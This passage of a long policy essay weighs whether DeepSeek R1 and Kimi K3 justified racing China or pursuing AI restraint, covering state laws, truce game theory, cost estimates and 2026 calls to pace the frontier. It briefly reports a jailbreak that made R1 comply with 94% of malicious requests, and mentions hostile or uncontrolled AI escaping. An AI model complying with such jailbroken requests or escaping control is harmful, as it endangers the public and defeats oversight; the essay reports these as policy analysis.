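| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked that day | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, owners of very large clusters | Reports on plans, security and test results |
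| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, outside audits, liability |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Public generative AI services in China | Lawful data, content limits, security assessment, registration |

Formally, DeepSeek had to meet more government requirements to launch a chatbot than OpenAI did. A defender of Sacks can answer that the two sets of rules have different purposes. Chinese regulators mainly want to control what a model says, and the Interim Measures exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. The Chinese rules did not limit how much compute DeepSeek used or stop it from publishing its weights abroad, and China had no binding rule aimed at catastrophic misuse. These points are correct, and they mean the Chinese rules probably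 caused DeepSeek little delay. But the American rules caused little delay either, and DeepSeek's heaviest legal constraint was the American chip controls.

### Whether R1 can show a cost of caution

If the Biden order had seriously slowed American laboratories, they should have done poorly while it was in force and pulled further ahead of Chinese ones after Trump revoked it. But OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, eleven months after Biden signed the order, and after the revocation Chinese models stayed roughly six to nine months behind on CAISI's scale. The comparison is crude, since Chinese laboratories could have sped up for unrelated reasons at the same time, but it shows no gain from revoking the order.

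Two weeks after Sacks claimed that American AI companies had been hamstrung, Vice President JD Vance undercut the claim. At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", but he also said American success in AI was "no accident" and credited it to "preserving an open regulatory environment" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). An open regulatory environment can't also have hamstrung the companies. Vance also said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), which is an argument about growth. His remarks on hostile foreign governments in the same speech concerned censorship, spying and theft.

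The race advocate's best answer drops the claim about the past and argues that R1 showed how thin the lead was, and that a country with a thin lead cannot risk the rules legislators were then proposing. The administration's wording also shifted from an existing burden to a future one. In January 2025 it said the Biden order imposed government control. By July, in the AI Action Plan, it wrote that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which reproduces the text).

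This version has some force, because rules with a fixed threshold cover more models over time. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for leading models was growing about four to five times a year. At fourfold annual growth, a developer that had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in mid-2024 would have passed 10²⁶ about eight months later. SB 1047 also needed only the governor's signature to become law, and bills modelled on it could have followed in other states.

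A proposed rule can also do damage before it takes effect, if investors hold back in anticipation. There is little sign that this happened here. Trump announced the Stargate project, a $500 billion plan for data centres, the day after revoking the order, but companies had planned it while the order was in force.

The remaining argument is a forecast about particular rules. It depends on the size of the lead and on how many months of delay a given rule would cause, and R1 provides only the size of the lead.

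### OpenAI's letter and the state laws

OpenAI made the most detailed version of the forecast. On 13 March 2025 Christopher Lehane, its head of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for the Action Plan. Lehane (2025) wrote that R1 was noteworthy "as a gauge of the state of this competition" and not for its abilities, which were at best on par with those of several American models. He concluded that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing".

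He then listed China's advantages, including the laws that American states were passing or considering. He argued that state officials can enforce these laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones, so they hold back only the American side. He counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. OpenAI asked the federal government to shield companies from state rules on frontier models, and named SB 1047 as an example. In exchange, companies would voluntarily cooperate with the government, such as by sharing information about risks and taking part in tests. In its public summary, OpenAI (2025) said the aim was to neutralise the benefit that China might draw from "overly burdensome state laws".

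The point about enforcement is sound. California can fine a company with offices in San Francisco, but it can do very little about weights that a company in Hangzhou has posted online. The argument is weaker on the size of the handicap, which Lehane did not estimate. SB 1047 had been vetoed more than five months earlier. Most of the 781 bills would never pass, and many concerned issues such as faked images or automated hiring, which don't affect how fast a company trains its next model. Astral Codex Ten roughly estimated that laws requiring safety plans and testing would cause a delay of a few days, or a month or two on a pessimistic reading.

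A better argument in the letter is that fifty different sets of rules cost more to follow than one. That is true for most industries and doesn't depend on China. It also supports a single national law at least as well as it supports having no law.

Lehane used the same reasoning on copyright. He wrote that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted books and articles whatever American courts decide, so the United States should protect its own companies' freedom to do so. Applied consistently, this reasoning would rule out almost any law that costs a company money and that China does not share, including privacy and product liability law, so applying it to safety rules in particular requires some further reason.

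OpenAI also had a direct commercial interest in the outcome. In its letter, Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. This offers another explanation for R1, though the letter did not connect the two. If the rate is right, followers would have been catching up cheaply in early 2025 under any set of state laws.

Congress took up the idea that spring. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would make the country lose its lead over China. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Republican governors and state attorneys general had objected to it, partly because it would have blocked enforcement of child safety and fraud laws that had nothing to do with competition with China.

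The administration then pursued part of this goal without Congress. The Action Plan of 23 July 2025, whose full title begins *Winning the Race*, directed agencies to consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI funding and to limit funds where a state's rules might make the money less effective. The plan also left room for states to pass "prudent laws" and kept some safety measures, including research into how models work, better testing, and CAISI evaluations of Chinese models.

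In December Trump signed another order against state AI laws, on the grounds that companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Sacks said he worried that "we could lose the AI race" with "1,200 different AI laws in the states". Bove (2026) reports both in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, along with Amodei's discomfort at leaving AI companies to govern themselves.

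### What the laboratories did with their release plans

Companies can give up caution without any change in the law. On the evening of 27 January 2025, Altman called R1 "an impressive model", promised that OpenAI would deliver much better models, and wrote that "we will pull up some releases".

It is hard to say how much OpenAI brought its releases forward. Four days later it released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and let free users try a reasoning model for the first time. But Altman had said on 17 January, before R1, that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so it arrived on schedule. The full o3 came out on 16 April, nearly four months after OpenAI announced it. In February Altman had said OpenAI would not release o3 separately, and he reversed that in early April. DeepSeek may have contributed to the change, but he did not give it as the reason.

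The evidence on testing is more worrying. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months in the past, and attributed the change to competitive pressure. Google, Meta and xAI were pressing OpenAI at least as hard as DeepSeek was. OpenAI's revised safety framework, published the same month, allowed the company to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the overall risk would not rise much. An open-weight Chinese model could trigger that clause. So R1 may have reduced American caution a little, though nobody outside OpenAI can separate its effect from that of American rivals.

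### Opposing safety rules and selling chips

Some people who cited China as a reason to oppose safety rules also wanted to sell China the chips it was short of. In mid-2025 Sacks argued against Biden's worldwide licensing rule for chips. "China is not years and years behind us in AI," he said, again guessing that it was three to six months behind. According to PC Gamer, the White House then explained that he had meant models, and that China was still years behind in chips. The administration later allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200 to China.

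The objection is that these positions conflict. If the lead is so short that paperwork endangers it, more chips for China should endanger it far more. Under Astral Codex Ten's conversion of compute into time, raising China's compute by a quarter through chip sales would advance China by five to ten weeks, about eleven times the delay the essay expects from safety rules. Tariffs raise a similar problem. Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100% on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made, on the same day as his "wake-up call" remarks. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that the tariffs would make American data centres much more expensive to build.

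Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answer that refusing to sell chips to China hands the whole Chinese market to Huawei, which would use the revenue to improve its own chips and then sell them worldwide. If Chinese developers keep buying from Nvidia, they keep writing software for its chips, and the profits pay for American research. The chips on offer are a generation behind the best. On this view, the race is over whose technology the world uses, which matters more than a few months' difference between two models.

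That position is coherent, but if the goal is market share, a lead of three to six months in model ability is no longer a reason to avoid a safety rule that causes a few days' delay. The prediction about dependence also looks doubtful since Beijing began restricting imports of approved Nvidia chips to protect its own manufacturers. Wang and Amodei don't face this problem, because both want tight chip controls. But Amodei, who cites the threat from China to argue for chip controls, also supports safety rules, so wanting to stay ahead of China does not settle whether to regulate AI.

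### Kimi K3 in Washington

Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science council, made almost the same argument in July 2026. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he called the result "concerning". He wrote that the United States was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race."

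Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reads the post as a reply to Anthropic. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed a law that would let the government block the release of a frontier model that failed independent safety tests, and would tie penalties to a company's worldwide revenue. The difficulty with any such law, Axios points out, is that American regulators can't stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing open weights.

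Like R1, K3 is evidence only that the American lead is short. It can't show that approval rules slowed American companies, because no such rules existed. K3 did well on GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional tasks across 44 occupations. It came third with 1,687 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,815 and GPT-5.6 Sol with about 1,748 (News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026)). It was much further behind them in hacking and expert mathematics.

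The effect of Anthropic's proposal on the American lead would depend on how Chinese developers catch up. Suppose every new American model waited three months for approval and Chinese developers were seven months behind. If they catch up by copying released models, they would get each new ability three months later than before, and the gap between American and Chinese releases would stay at seven months. If they work independently, the gap would shrink to four months. In both cases, the American company could keep using the finished model in its own research while it waited. A hold on releases therefore hurts sales and public prestige more than research, unless the tests stop a company from training its next model. Sacks's warning applies most strongly to a model that fails its tests and stays blocked while an equally capable Chinese model is free to download.

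Other people drew different conclusions from Kimi K3. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reports that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, asked why American companies were spending around $1 trillion if China could do this for far less, and wanted Congress to investigate. Khosla and Marcus both held their views before K3, as Sacks had held his before R1.

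K3 also led some people to ask for more regulation of Chinese models. Ball, who had written one of the more careful essays on R1, was OpenAI's head of strategy by 2026. News Anyway reports that he called strong open-weight models "decelerationist" because they "deter AI capex", meaning companies' spending on data centres. The idea is that a free model near the frontier takes away paying customers, so investors expect smaller profits and American companies build less. If so, Chinese releases could slow American AI without any American restraint. Ball suggested that the administration's best move would be to create "regulatory risk" around Chinese open models, for instance through official warnings about hidden backdoors that would scare off banks. He later said this was a prediction, not a recommendation.

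Sacks called such tactics "completely unacceptable" and accused the leading closed laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Ball's account of investment is also incomplete. Thorbecke argues in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* that open models mostly move revenue to the companies that run the models and sell the chips, and those companies build data centres too.

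The administration was divided as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions on Chinese AI companies were "on the table" and accused them of theft through distillation. In response, 179 start-ups and founders signed a letter against banning foreign models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed another letter, which warned against treating ordinary distillation as misappropriation. OpenAI's signature is consistent with its accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot only if the offence is getting the outputs by deception, not training on them.

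### The White House since September 2026

Trump did not change his public position when Amodei and Altman themselves called for slower development in September 2026. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The same day, he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

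The accord includes some of the same measures as the state laws that Sacks and OpenAI opposed, such as internal controls and outside checks. By signing it, the administration accepted that the country can adopt such measures without losing its lead, at least while companies remain free to drop them. It still objects to requiring them by law. A law that required the same audits would take about as much staff time as the accord does, but it would bind companies that wanted to stop, and a state or federal agency might add to it later. Whether that added risk outweighs the benefit of guaranteed compliance is a question about American regulators, and R1 and K3 provide almost no evidence on it.

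## How the episode was used to argue for restraint

Restraint advocates also took R1 as support for what they already believed, though their reasons were not all consistent. Some thought a close race made a truce more attractive, and some thought no American lead could last. Others worried more about the panic over R1 than about the model itself, or argued that safety rules cost too little to affect the race.

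### A truce between close rivals

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the most direct argument for restraint based on DeepSeek six weeks after R1 came out. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they describe a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent still has ten miles to go, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race if they can. Goldstein and Salib think the United States and China are in the second situation if China has caught up, because each country then has a real chance of losing. A country averse to the risk of permanent domination should therefore prefer a deal.

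They put no values on the outcomes, but invented ones make the logic clearer. Suppose winning is worth 50 to a country, losing is worth −100, and having no race is worth 0. If the country's chance of winning is p, the expected value of racing is

50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100

If winning the race is worth 50, losing it −100 and a truce 0, a country expects to gain by racing only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds. Both countries prefer a truce as long as neither's chance is higher than that. At even odds, each expects to lose 25 by racing, but a country with a 90% chance expects to gain 35 and would refuse a truce. This result depends on losing doing more harm than winning does good. If losing were worth −50, the country with the better odds would always want to race, and the argument for a truce would work only at exact parity.

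R1 affects this argument by changing p, America's chance of winning, but Goldstein and Salib doubted that it had changed it much. They noted that OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger model, and that DeepSeek might have distilled its abilities from OpenAI. Their case for a truce therefore depends on China having caught up, and later tests kept placing Chinese models six to nine months behind. Nobody knows what chance of winning a lead of that size gives America. A race advocate can accept the whole argument and still say that the chance is better than two in three.

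Goldstein and Salib also concede that racing is rational in one case. The prize in a footrace is the same whether the winner is ahead by an inch or a mile, but a country might gain more from each further step ahead in AI. In their example, a 5% advantage in AI brings about 5% more of the world's output, and a 10% advantage brings 20%. They call this a race with momentum. AI would be such a race if capable systems began to speed up economic growth or their own improvement, and the leader should then invest more as its lead grows. They answer that two countries starting from a tie gain the least from their first steps, and that each can cancel the other's gains by matching them.

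That answer does not cover a country that is already ahead. The United States has a lead of several months and roughly ten times China's compute, so if AI does have momentum, their own model implies that it should race. The remaining defence of restraint is to doubt that AI has momentum, as two other law professors, Arbel and Tokson, do in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). They treat self-improving AI as the strongest case for a lasting lead, but they expect returns to diminish, as they usually do in technology, and hardware and electricity to become the limits. If so, the follower would catch up soon after its own systems began improving themselves. This doubt is reasonable but unproven, and it concerns AI systems much stronger than R1.

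### Whether a truce could hold

At even odds, the invented values above produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If China races, the United States expects −25 if it races and −100 if it stops. If China stops, the United States gains 50 if it races and 0 if it stops too. Both countries therefore race, although each would prefer that both stop.

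This is why race advocates usually reply that China would race anyway. Mateusz, who wrote a long critique of the race for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that they make this claim more often than the claim that racing would be worthwhile even if it provoked China to race, which is harder to defend. But a Chinese official has the same reason to expect the United States to race.

A truce can still be worth signing if cheating is unlikely enough. If the United States expects China to secretly break the truce with probability c, and a secret breach always succeeds, the truce is worth −100c. With even odds of winning the race, the truce is better than racing as long as c is below 25%. If America's chance of winning is 60%, racing is worth −10 on average, and the United States should accept no more than a 10% chance of cheating. A country therefore needs more reliable inspections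 when it is more likely to win the race.

Goldstein and Salib cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia limited their nuclear weapons and checked each other's compliance, though they acknowledge that its verification measures broke down during the war in Ukraine. They expect the most powerful AI systems to need large, conspicuous industrial sites that inspectors could find. In their view, DeepSeek's small cluster does not weaken this point, because the same methods on a much larger cluster would produce a much better model.

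That holds only if dangerous models need very large clusters. DeepSeek appears to have trained V4-Pro on 2,000 to 2,500 advanced chips, and outsiders learned which kind of chip only from traces in the weights DeepSeek published. A laboratory breaking a truce would not publish its weights, so outsiders would not have that evidence.

To get around the problem, a second essay, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), proposes that the two governments merge leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one laboratory with the most money, talent and compute in the world. Each country would get its own version of every model, and the two would split the computing power for running them roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib reject AI disarmament as a "nonstarter" because a country that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicine, science and growth that would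 come with it, while one that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools. They also see a problem with sharing models between separate laboratories. Software can be copied freely, but neither country could be sure that the other was sharing its best model.

It would be very hard to persuade Washington to accept the split. If the United States has ten units of computing power and China has one, an equal division would take 4.5 units, or 45% of its capacity, from the United States. Each government would also still have to verify that the other had no better laboratory hidden somewhere, which is most of the verification problem again. The joint laboratory would work at the frontier, so the proposal aims to reduce rivalry, not to slow AI. For people who think the next generation of models is dangerous in anyone's hands, the only gain would be that it was built under calmer conditions.

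For such a person, the important number is the chance x that a race ends with an AI system nobody controls, an outcome with a payoff of −100 for both countries. The expected value of racing becomes 150p(1 − x) − 100. If x is 10%, a country needs a 74% chance of winning for racing to be worthwhile. If x is above one-third, even a country that is certain to win loses by racing. The dilemma also changes, because neither side would want to race alone. A truce would then hold without the temptation to cheat, as long as each side believed the other had stopped.

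Roussel and colleagues (2026) used game theory to study the same choice. Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium* summarises their paper as finding that racing is not always the best strategy and that, under specific conditions, self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Most of the disagreement about a truce is therefore about x, and R1 provides no evidence about x.

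### Advances that spread within months

Connor Leahy, then head of the AI safety company Conjecture, thought x was close to one for AI smarter than people. In *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher*, he argued that R1 rested on engineering tricks rather than a deep scientific breakthrough, and that its training code was simple enough for other teams to copy. He wrote that any American innovation would reach other countries within a few months, making a lead "a fleeting illusion" unless governments restricted research on the most powerful systems. He warned that North Korea and other hostile states could copy American advances too. He wanted an international ban on developing superintelligence, with mutual monitoring, as for chemical weapons and human cloning.

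The record of fast following supports the first half of this argument. But a lead that stays at six to nine months is still real, because the leader always has something the follower will not have until later.

Restricting what laboratories publish would not have stopped R1, since OpenAI never published o1's method. A restriction would have had to stop OpenAI from building o1, or at least from showing it to anyone. If only the United States adopted such a rule, Chinese laboratories would use the time to catch up, so Leahy's argument requires a global ban.

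Race advocates can reply that leaks are a reason for better security, not for giving up. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute those leads to factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper. AI spreads through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. But training also needs chips, which come from the kind of industry where leads do last, so the United States may be able to protect its hardware for longer than its ideas.

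A more awkward reply came from people who shared Leahy's premise. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for* (2025), a reprinted column by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, dismissed the hope of containing the technology as a "self-serving fiction". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, concluded that if the United States became secretive, innovation would happen elsewhere. If a few thousand chips and simple code are enough to follow the leader, a worldwide ban is also hard to enforce. Leahy's comparison with chemical weapons has the weakness Goldstein and Salib identified in disarmament, because countries that gave up nerve gas did not have to give up much else. His ban is most plausible if superintelligence needs far more hardware than DeepSeek used, since inspectors could look for the hardware.

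Leahy also misjudged the politics. He hoped that Trump would strike the deal and counted David Sacks among the White House figures who worried about superhuman AI, but Sacks used R1 to argue against safety rules.

### The danger in the panic

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, led the first International AI Safety Report, which came out days after R1. He worried less about who was ahead than about how people were reacting. He told Sky News that military and economic races lead to "cutting corners on ethics, cutting corners on responsibility and on safety", and that this was unavoidable (Clarke, 2025, *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*). In an interview in VinFuture's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he also worried about DeepSeek itself, saying that terrorists could use freely downloadable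 models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and that the models were becoming cheaper and stronger.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged people in its 2025 newsletter *The AI 'Shadow of Evil'* to stop describing DeepSeek as an episode in a contest between two countries. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, had argued in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that nobody could win an arms race between the United States and China. In the later *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepted that the competition and its risks are real, but warned that moving as fast as possible while denying China as many chips as possible could still turn out far worse than the threat this strategy is meant to meet.

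Some advocates of restraint fear a security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look aggressive to the other. Arbel and Tokson argue that when a government treats AI as a race, it invests more, its rival responds, and the response confirms that there was a race. Mateusz gives an example from before R1, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report cited no evidence that Beijing was trying to do the same. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the aggressive American approach risks undoing progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

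There is some evidence that racing reduces caution. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered the military to integrate AI quickly because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He openly accepted less reliable systems in exchange for speed. OpenAI's shorter safety tests in 2025 may be another example, though its American rivals probably had more to do with them than DeepSeek, which gave people another reason to hurry when they were already doing so.

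Race advocates reply that the danger is Chinese AI, and that calmer American rhetoric would not remove it. They can point to official backing, since China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report and Beijing announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund. But that fund is about a sixtieth of the $500 billion that Stargate's backers announced in the same month, so it is weak evidence of a crash programme. Mateusz found that in early 2025 the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among many and was mostly interested in particular applications. Still, Bengio overstates his case when he calls cut corners unavoidable, because a country can race and still require tests. Another restraint advocate tried to estimate how much the tests would slow it down.

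### The price of the current safety bills

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten accepts for the sake of argument that the US is in an AI race with China, but argues that safety rules would barely affect it. He estimates that the rules add 1% to 2% to training costs, which would reduce a tenfold American lead in compute to about 9.8-fold. He equates the tenfold lead with one to two years. His cost estimate depends on a few guesses.

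He bases his figure for testing on the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, which he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He rounds up to $25 million for a company with higher salaries. His estimate of the cost of training is weaker. He guesses $25 billion to $75 billion for OpenAI's GPT-6, and the lower figure is about fifty times what OpenAI spent on all its final training runs in 2024. If the true cost were $2.5 billion, testing alone would add 1%. If staff and delay still multiplied the cost of testing by ten, the total increase would be 10%. The American advantage would then fall to about 9.1-fold, a loss of two weeks to a month.

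By Alexander's conversion of compute into time, a 2% increase in cost shortens the American lead by the same three to six days whether the advantage in compute is tenfold or twofold. With the smaller advantage, those days are only a larger share of the lead, about 3% instead of 1%. Alexander argues that chip policy matters far more. He cites an Institute for Progress projection that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, about 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large chip sales to China. By the same conversion, a drop from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

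Translating everything into money leaves out delay. If a rule held up a model for a month, the company would lose 11% to 17% of a measured lead of six to nine months, however cheap the test was. None of the bills he discusses requires such a wait, so his conclusion still holds for them, but it would not automatically apply to a law that required approval before release.

Alexander also thinks that safety rules might help the United States. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they protect their weights, which could make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them and for a hostile AI to escape. Safety advocates also want chips that report their location, which would expose smuggling. Visible American concern for safety might strengthen Chinese officials who share it. He concedes that other rules could do real harm. Colorado's AI Act makes schools, hospitals and businesses assess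 their AI systems for discrimination every year, which could discourage the everyday use of AI, where he expects China to compete hardest.

His treatment of a full pause is the weakest part of his argument. He leaves it out because most people who discuss one want a mutual pause, and he quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that China would sign. He describes their aims fairly, but Congress can bind only American companies, and a campaign for a treaty could easily end in a law that applies at home while the negotiations stall. A unilateral pause of six months would set American companies back 30 to 60 times as much as the bills he counted.

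Many policies also fall between disclosure rules and a treaty. Less than a year after Alexander's essay, OpenAI had paused its largest training run, and Anthropic had proposed a law that would let the government block a dangerous model. Alexander expected stronger demands to come eventually, and he guessed that some of his opponents wanted to stop the safety movement before then. The best reply to him is that a 1% rule can create the agency that later enforces a much larger one. Evidence for this argument about how regulation grows would have to come from other industries, since the DeepSeek episode provides none.

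### Near parity and a wide lead

These arguments do not all make the same assumption about how close the race is. Goldstein and Salib's truce appeals to both countries only if they are close. Alexander argues that the United States is far enough ahead to accept his rules, and that its advantage in compute carries over to its models. Leahy thinks there is hardly any lead.

A restraint advocate can partly reconcile the two arguments by separating models from chips. Chinese models are months behind American ones, while America has about ten times as much computing power. But chips would also decide a long race, so a tenfold advantage should raise America's chance of winning, p, possibly to the point where a truce is no longer worth it. Anyone who cites both arguments has to say which gap determines p.

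Combining these arguments also makes it hard to use a model release as evidence against restraint. If a Chinese model is close to American ones, advocates of restraint can argue for a truce, and if it is far behind, they can argue that there is room for rules. Race advocates can also fit either result to their position, since they can argue that a narrow lead leaves no room for rules and that a wide one means the United States can win, so R1 could hardly have counted against either side.

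The arguments lead to different policies, since a wide lead supports rules that the United States adopts alone and near parity supports a deal with China. The actual lead of six to nine months easily supports the low-burden rules that Alexander describes. It supports a truce only for someone who puts a high value on avoiding defeat or thinks a race would probably end badly for everyone.

### Whether China would restrain itself

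A deal requires a partner, and DeepSeek had made safety promises a month before it released R1. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, reports that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. They promised to have testers look for severe threats, be open about what their models can and cannot do, set up internal security teams, and put safeguards in place for open-source releases.

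The text closely resembles the commitments that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made at a summit in Seoul that May. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The main difference is that the Chinese commitments have no red lines, whereas the Seoul signatories agreed to define levels of risk that a model should not exceed and to say what they would do if one did. Singer suggests that Beijing did not want to look restrictive while trying to show support for the industry.

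Both sets of commitments are voluntary, but the Chinese set has government backing through the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which guides the industry alliance that organised it. An earlier pledge from the same alliance, in 2019 and 2020, became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Chinese commitments are therefore modest evidence that China might eventually regulate dangerous abilities, and evidence against the claim that Chinese companies face no expectations about safety.

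DeepSeek's later record is less encouraging. CAISI reported in September 2025 that the May version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticizes a later model, V3.2. It argues that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that this was "no reason to skip safety testing", since a DeepSeek model eventually will be. Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so DeepSeek cannot correct a mistake after release the way OpenAI can. The December promise to test for severe threats should therefore have mattered more for DeepSeek than for most of the companies that made it.

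Governments had agreed on very little by then. Singer names one concrete result, an understanding between Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Reuters reported that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Washington also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The talks commit neither country to slowing down. For restraint advocates, they are useful as a place to negotiate inspections, without which the prisoner's dilemma remains.

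### The calls to pace the frontier

By the summer of 2026 some of the people building the leading models were asking for the ability to slow down. In June OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later thezvi counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Almost half were from Anthropic, where about one employee in ten signed.

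The letter says that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, and that the world lacks the tools to slow it together. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It does not mention China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in the same position as countries in the truce argument, since none of them can risk slowing down alone.

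Some signatories were more explicit about China. Ball wrote that a mechanism for pacing could start with the United States and China and add other countries later. Micah Carroll, his colleague at OpenAI, feared that "no nation will win" a race to the bottom.

The long-held objection that a pause would hand China an advantage came back at once. Fortune (2026) reported it along with some experts' answer that a deal should resemble nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* described the Trump administration's view that international governance of AI would weaken the United States against China, but said that view might be softening. The administration was already willing to hold back American models for other reasons. Fortune reports that Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos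 5, went offline for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls.

The China argument has little force against the letter itself, because developing ways to verify a slowdown does not delay American AI progress. Tools that can locate chips would also help enforce export controls. A race advocate can object that once the tools exist, Washington may use them on American companies alone. Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, thought the letter was too soft because "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction. thezvi thought that vagueness was necessary to get so many signatures.

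Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of development, and then global cooperation. Anthropic adopted the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei still held that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead over China.

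The limit is about right as a rule for staying ahead, though it assumes that Chinese projects could advance without an American model to follow. It also works only once, because a country that uses up a seven-month lead on a seven-month pause has no lead left for the next emergency unless it regains one.

The replies mostly ignored the limit. Johnson and Leavy both objected as if Amodei had proposed letting China pass the United States, which the limit was meant to prevent.

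Amodei's position differs from the other restraint arguments in how it treats China. He wants to keep chips from Chinese companies and, as Willison records, he called that summer for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Both measures would lengthen the American lead, and by his rule a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. Goldstein and Salib proposed their joint laboratory as an alternative to chip restrictions because they expect a country that is losing badly to become more dangerous. In their analysis, a country with much better odds also has less reason to accept a truce. So a policy that allows a longer unilateral slowdown may make a mutual one harder to negotiate.
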